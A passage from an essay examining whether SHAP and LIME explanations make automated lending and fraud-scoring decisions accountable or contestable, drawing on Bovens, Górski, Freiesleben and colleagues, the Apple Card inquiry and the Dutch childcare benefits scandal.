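A minimum like that limits the damage to depositors and the financial system even if nobody knows why the model went wrong. Lending to individuals has no obvious equivalent, since a bank could hold plenty of capital and still refuse Alice because of a mistake in her file.

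## Whether explaining a model makes its use accountable

Suppose Alice's bank passes every test so far, with a chart that describes the model faithfully, comes out the same on every run, and makes sense to her. She now knows how the model reached 0.41. But the bank also chose a cut-off of 0.50, and if it had chosen 0.40, she would have got the loan. The bars on her chart would have been the same with either cut-off, because they compare her with the average applicant.

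Someone at the bank also chose what the model should predict and which past loans it should learn from. A bad choice of target can do harm that no attribution reveals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of using health costs to stand in for health needs. A patient who can't get to a doctor costs little, however ill she is. A perfect attribution would show which details lowered her predicted cost, but not that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

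McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods describe a model but don't justify it. A model gives an input a large weight because doing so produced accurate results in training. To find out whether that was a good reason, one has to ask the people who set up the training.

### What accountability requires

Bovens defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition also fits a bank and its regulator. The forum could instead be a court, an auditor or a journalist.

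A SHAP chart sent to Alice provides very little accountability. It explains the model's output rather than the bank's conduct, and it doesn't justify either. If she finds the refusal unfair, the bank doesn't have to answer her questions or face any consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Some think it is enough for the actor to report and debate its conduct. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions because it distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who often can't punish anyone but can be very effective at getting people redress.

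On this definition, transparency helps accountability but doesn't amount to it. The bank could publish a chart for every decision, and there might still be nobody whose job was to read the charts. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* that seeing inside a system doesn't give anyone the power to change it, so they recommend examining the whole arrangement of people and technology around an algorithm.

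People also call an organisation accountable when it is open and responsible, and Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* recognises this sense of the word, in which accountability is a virtue. A defender of attributions could therefore object that Bovens's case depends on choosing the narrow definition. A bank that sends out charts without being asked may well have the virtue. But the narrow kind is more useful to Alice, because an open and well-meaning bank can still leave a wrong refusal in place.

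### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies a similar distinction to credit scoring. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone reaches a conclusion from the reasons that support it. A judge, for example, has to give reasons that others can examine, but she doesn't have to describe which neurons fired while she was deciding the case. Górski thinks technical explanations of AI too often describe the process that produced a decision instead of giving reasons for it.

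Górski also compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who uses an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a judge can't justify a ruling just by saying the expert decided the matter. Similarly, a bank shouldn't be able to justify a refusal by pointing to a score. Górski wants the bank to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, with an argument that connects them to the decision.

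For Alice, that might look like this (the figures are invented):

> We refuse applicants who score below 0.50, because in past years so many of them failed to repay that we could not cover our losses. Your score was 0.41, mainly because our records show an account balance of $3,000. We use balances because borrowers with small ones have defaulted more often.

She could dispute almost every part of this. The balance might be wrong, it might be a poor guide in her case, or the bank might have set its cut-off needlessly high. Her chart didn't give her the information she needed to raise any of these objections.

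Górski calls bare technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they formally comply with transparency rules but don't help consumers. He relies partly on studies in which lawyers and other prospective users didn't know how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. This criticism is fair for raw charts, but a bank can explain a chart in plain language. Górski accepts that engineers can use attributions to look for bugs and biases.

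Górski's contrast between explanation and justification can also be overstated, because a justification is easy to make up. The bank could write Alice a persuasive letter about her balance when its model had actually refused her because of her postcode. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the details of a case, supported by a layer of logical rules, which would make persuasive letters even easier to produce. Someone therefore has to check that the stated reasons are the ones the model used, and a faithful explanation would help with that.

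Even an accurate explanation of a model wouldn't cover the choices its developers made. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that to know why a model has the rules it does, people need an account of how it was built.

### Contesting a decision or changing the next one

Alice could accept the refusal and try to get a different decision next time, perhaps by saving more. Researchers call such a change recourse. Or she could argue that the refusal was wrong and ask the bank to reverse it. Researchers call her ability to do this contestability. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) reports that contestability has been studied much less than recourse. One likely reason is that organisations have little incentive to provide evidence against their own decisions.

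Seeking recourse and challenging a decision require different information. Alice can't change her age, so knowing that it affected the decision doesn't help her seek recourse. In a challenge, age might be the most important input, because the bank may have no right to count it against her. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes a cooperative relationship, whereas in a challenge the two sides have opposed interests. And if the refusal was a mistake, advice to save more leaves Alice to make up for the bank's error.

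Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the bank's own aims. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and it accepts a certain risk by setting a cut-off on the probability of repayment. They distinguish four levels of error, listed here from the strongest ground for a challenge to the weakest:

| Level | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative | Alice would have repaid, but the bank refused her. |
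| Epistemic | People with Alice's true details repay often enough to pass the cut-off, but the bank refused her. |
| Somewhere contestable | The bank would make the wrong decision about someone with similar details. |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar details, even if the decision is right. |

Either of the first two would be a reason to reverse Alice's refusal. The other two may concern only people like her.

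The scheme treats the bank's target and cut-off as given, so "normative" here covers only whether the bank followed its own rule, not whether that rule was fair. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, such as discrimination, but they leave those grounds to other researchers.

### When an explanation defies common sense

Alice might seem to have a case if an explanation clashed with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues credit Selbst and Barocas with the most detailed version of this idea, in which people compare an explanation with their intuitions about what should matter.

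In data on 1,000 German loans, a large decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME gave the amount requested a positive coefficient, 0.0614. The applicant could reasonably object that borrowing 38 marks more doesn't make anyone a safer customer.

If two requests this similar deserve the same answer, the tree must be wrong about one of them. But the bank could reply that it should have refused both. The applicant would then have found an error in a similar case without showing that the bank wrongly refused her.

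The tree was also a poor model. It was right about 68% of the time, and approving everybody would have been slightly better, since 70% of the loans in the data were good. The example shows how such a clash can arise, but not how often it would in a model that a bank had tested properly.

A LIME coefficient with the wrong sign supports an even weaker conclusion. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this with an invented model that approves an applicant. The mirror image of their example covers a refusal. Income runs from 0 to 1, the true chance of repayment equals income, and the cut-off is 0.5:

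| Income | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Refuse | Refuse |

The model's estimate falls by 0.1 whenever income rises by 0.05, so LIME gives income a coefficient of −2, which fits the estimates perfectly. The sign is wrong, because people with higher incomes are more likely to repay. All three decisions are right even though the estimates behind them are wrong. An applicant with an income of 0.40 could prove that the model gets the effect of income backwards, and the bank would still have followed its own rule in refusing her.

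Even this weak conclusion depends on several conditions. The intuition has to be correct, and intuitions about lending sometimes aren't. Exceptionally high incomes, for instance, may come from irregular self-employment. LIME also has to draw its altered copies from close to the applicant and vary the inputs independently. Finally, its linear model has to fit well enough:

average squared error of the fit < variance of (coefficient × input)

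Suppose the model were accurate near the applicant, so that its estimates never fell as income rose. It would come closest to LIME's falling line by staying flat, and the average squared error would then equal the variance on the right of the condition. If the error is smaller than that, the model's estimates must fall somewhere as income rises, and they are wrong there.

LIME's standard software for tabular data doesn't meet the closeness condition, so the mistake could be far from Alice. SHAP is no better suited to the task, because the signs of its values don't reliably show which way a small change in an input would move the score.

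A clash with common sense could still make an error in Alice's own case somewhat more likely. How much more likely depends on how often models make errors near people they judge correctly. If most models have errors somewhere, as Freiesleben and colleagues think, finding one is nearly as likely when the refusal is right as when it is wrong. A gross error very close to a borderline applicant is probably stronger evidence that her refusal was wrong, and a sensible bank would look at her file again.

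### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data, and facts the model did not use.

The first depends on model multiplicity, the existence of several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Suppose the bank trains ten models by the same process, varying choices such as the random seed. They perform about equally well, but four approve Alice and six refuse her. If the right decision for someone with her details is to approve, six models are wrong. If it is to refuse, four are wrong. So whichever decision is right, at least four of the ten models get it wrong:

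chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4

The 0.4 is an estimate, because the ten models are only a sample of those the process could have produced. Small samples underestimate the bound on average. If half of the possible models approved Alice, the true bound would be 0.5, but estimates from samples of ten would average about 0.38. A single sample can also overestimate the bound. If only 20% of the possible models approved her, a sample of ten would still include four or more approvals about 12% of the time.

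The 40% is how often models built this way get Alice's case wrong, though she could easily misread it as the chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusing her was the right decision, the mistaken models are the four that approve her, and the bank's own model was correct.

The theorem also assumes that Alice's data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The bank could also argue that most of the models give the same result as the one it used. But if it can't explain why it used one of the six instead of one of the four, its position is weak, and it should at least have a person review her application.

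Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling applicants how far the models disagree about them. The bank should draw the models at random from those that perform well, without regard to the applicant's details. Otherwise it could choose ten that agree. Attributions don't show this disagreement, because each chart describes only one model. Alice's chart could be perfectly faithful to the bank's model even if four equally accurate models approved her.

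The case is simpler when the data are wrong. Suppose the bank recorded Alice's balance as $3,000 because it overlooked a savings account, and she can prove that she had $9,000. The bank reruns the model with the correct figure, and the score is 0.51, just above the cut-off. Under its own rule, the bank should now give her the loan. To refuse, it would have to argue that the model was unreliable, which would be awkward for a lender that uses it every day. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to be able to see the data used about them and try a limited number of other values in the model.

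A neglected fact can matter even if the data are correct and the model is as good as it could be. If a professor accuses a student of cheating, the student can produce her drafts and handwritten notes, and the professor will take them into account. An automated system uses only the inputs its developers chose. Alice might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, but the bank's form has no box for it, so her chart doesn't show it.

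Freiesleben and colleagues support this third ground with a theorem. If a lender makes the best possible predictions both with and without an extra fact, using the fact can't increase the expected number of mistakes. A particular decision could still get worse, because the theorem is about averages. The theorem also assumes that the lender knows the fact for everyone. In practice, people would mostly submit facts that help their case, and a lender would have to allow for that.

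The bank also has no model of how a job contract affects the chance of repayment, so Alice would have to argue the point, and the two sides would probably negotiate. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that answering every such submission and training several models could be costly. They reply that if an organisation can't afford to support challenges, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision. This is persuasive for mortgages and welfare benefits, but less so for a small credit limit, where an organisation might reasonably offer a quick human review instead.

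### An attribution as a reason to look again

It may be unfair to expect an attribution to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to reverse a decision from evidence that shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. They adopt the lower standard for contestability. Freiesleben and colleagues also accept that an error near someone's case can be a starting point.

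Alice's chart could meet the lower standard if it surprised her. Suppose she has $9,000 and considers herself a careful saver. The chart shows that her balance lowered her score more than anything else, so she asks the bank what figure it used and learns it was $3,000. Without the chart, she might have argued about her income instead.

The chart helps in this way only if the bar surprises her, and some errors don't produce surprising bars. Huang and Grote discuss a similar problem with counterfactual explanations. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain level, and she knows hers is already below it, she will spot the mistake. But the bank might mention a different input instead. Huang and Grote think it would be much easier to ask her to confirm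 her records.

Checking the recorded data directly is the better way to find errors in a short file. When a model has hundreds of inputs, an attribution can still suggest which records to check first. The bank could print the recorded figure next to each bar in the attribution chart, which would take almost no extra work.

An attribution may also be useful when the objection is to the input itself. Huang and Grote describe Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs. Employers turned him down after a personality test. An attribution with a large negative value for the test could have pointed him to the test as the input to challenge. He would then have needed to show that his illness had affected his answers but didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the claim about his work, but another applicant with the same attribution might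 have had no such evidence.

The employer can also choose explanations that don't help the applicant, and has an incentive to do so. Even an honest employer might need to provide many explanations. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. To rule out discrimination, someone would have to test every combination of characteristics. There are three combinations for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

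Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model. An organisation would have to limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private information. Many people also wouldn't know what to ask, so Huang and Grote would give them a case worker who understood the law, the statistics and the model. They present this as one possible arrangement and concede that it would be expensive. The case worker might well start from an attribution, but would provide most of the help themselves.

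### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the department, the state's financial regulator, settled this dispute about a model.

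The department used regression analysis on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and looked for any policy of treating women differently. It found no unlawful discrimination.

SHAP or LIME attributions couldn't have settled whether the bank treated women fairly. Sex wasn't an input to the model, so it wouldn't have appeared in an attribution chart, and a chart for one couple couldn't show how the bank treated women in general. The department needed the outcomes for a large number of women and men, and the power to make the bank hand them over.

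Attributions might have answered the couples' own question much better. When the department asked about individual complaints, the bank, Goldman Sachs, could name the factors behind every decision, such as debts, income and missed payments. Husbands and wives who shared their finances often had quite different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. They could have learned this in 2019 from a clear list of the main factors. The department thought the lack of transparency had caused confusion that the bank could have reduced.

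The women's credit limits rose because the bank reviewed their files within days of the complaints. It raised the limits of the entrepreneur's wife and a second woman, whose husband co-founded Apple, to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that had made customers wait six months before they could appeal. An explanation would have been of limited use to a customer who had to wait that long to act on it, and most customers don't have a famous husband who can get their case reviewed sooner.

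The inquiry also left open whether the rules themselves were just, a question no one could have settled by describing the bank's model, however accurately. The department noted that lawful inputs such as income and credit history can reflect past discrimination, and it called for stronger laws.

The largest penalties were unrelated to how the model set credit limits. In October 2024 the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, ordered Goldman Sachs to pay $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty, and fined Apple $25 million. It found that Goldman Sachs had misled customers about interest-free payment plans and refunds. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* also mentions mishandled disputes and damaged credit reports.

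### Fraud scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a better case for attributions. The tax authority used a model to select claims for scrutiny. Amnesty International reported in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) that the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, most of them from low-income families and a disproportionate number from ethnic minorities. According to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), Amnesty found that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and that people without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores.

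Unlike sex in the Apple Card case, citizenship was an input, so an attribution chart could have shown its contribution. An auditor who repeatedly saw that contribution for foreign parents would have had good reason to ask why citizenship was included. But a list of the inputs would have given the auditor the same reason to ask. The tax authority also didn't need SHAP to discover the risk criteria, because it had drawn them up itself. The parents lacked someone with access to the model and the authority to object.

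An attribution would have revealed less about what officials did with the scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy. A parent can fill in a form inaccurately without committing fraud, yet Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that the authorities penalised families on suspicion of fraud alone. Even a perfect explanation of why a claim looked inaccurate wouldn't have justified treating the parent as a criminal.

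Politico also reports that Chermaine Leysner received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance from 2008 onwards. The authority introduced its risk system only in 2013, so no attribution for that system could have explained her letter.

The scandal brought down the Dutch government, which is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but that didn't by itself repay the families. In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva called for a ban on using nationality or ethnicity to score people's fraud risk. They also wanted the government to hold those responsible to account and give the victims an effective remedy.

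In Rotterdam, journalists examined a similar system themselves. The city had used an algorithm since 2018 to score people for risk of welfare fraud. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe how the investigative group Lighthouse Reports obtained information through a request to the city and ran realistic tests of the model on anonymised data about residents. In March 2023 the group published an article criticising the algorithm as invasive and biased. Because the journalists could run the model, they could investigate their own questions, which they could not have done if the city had sent them only SHAP charts.
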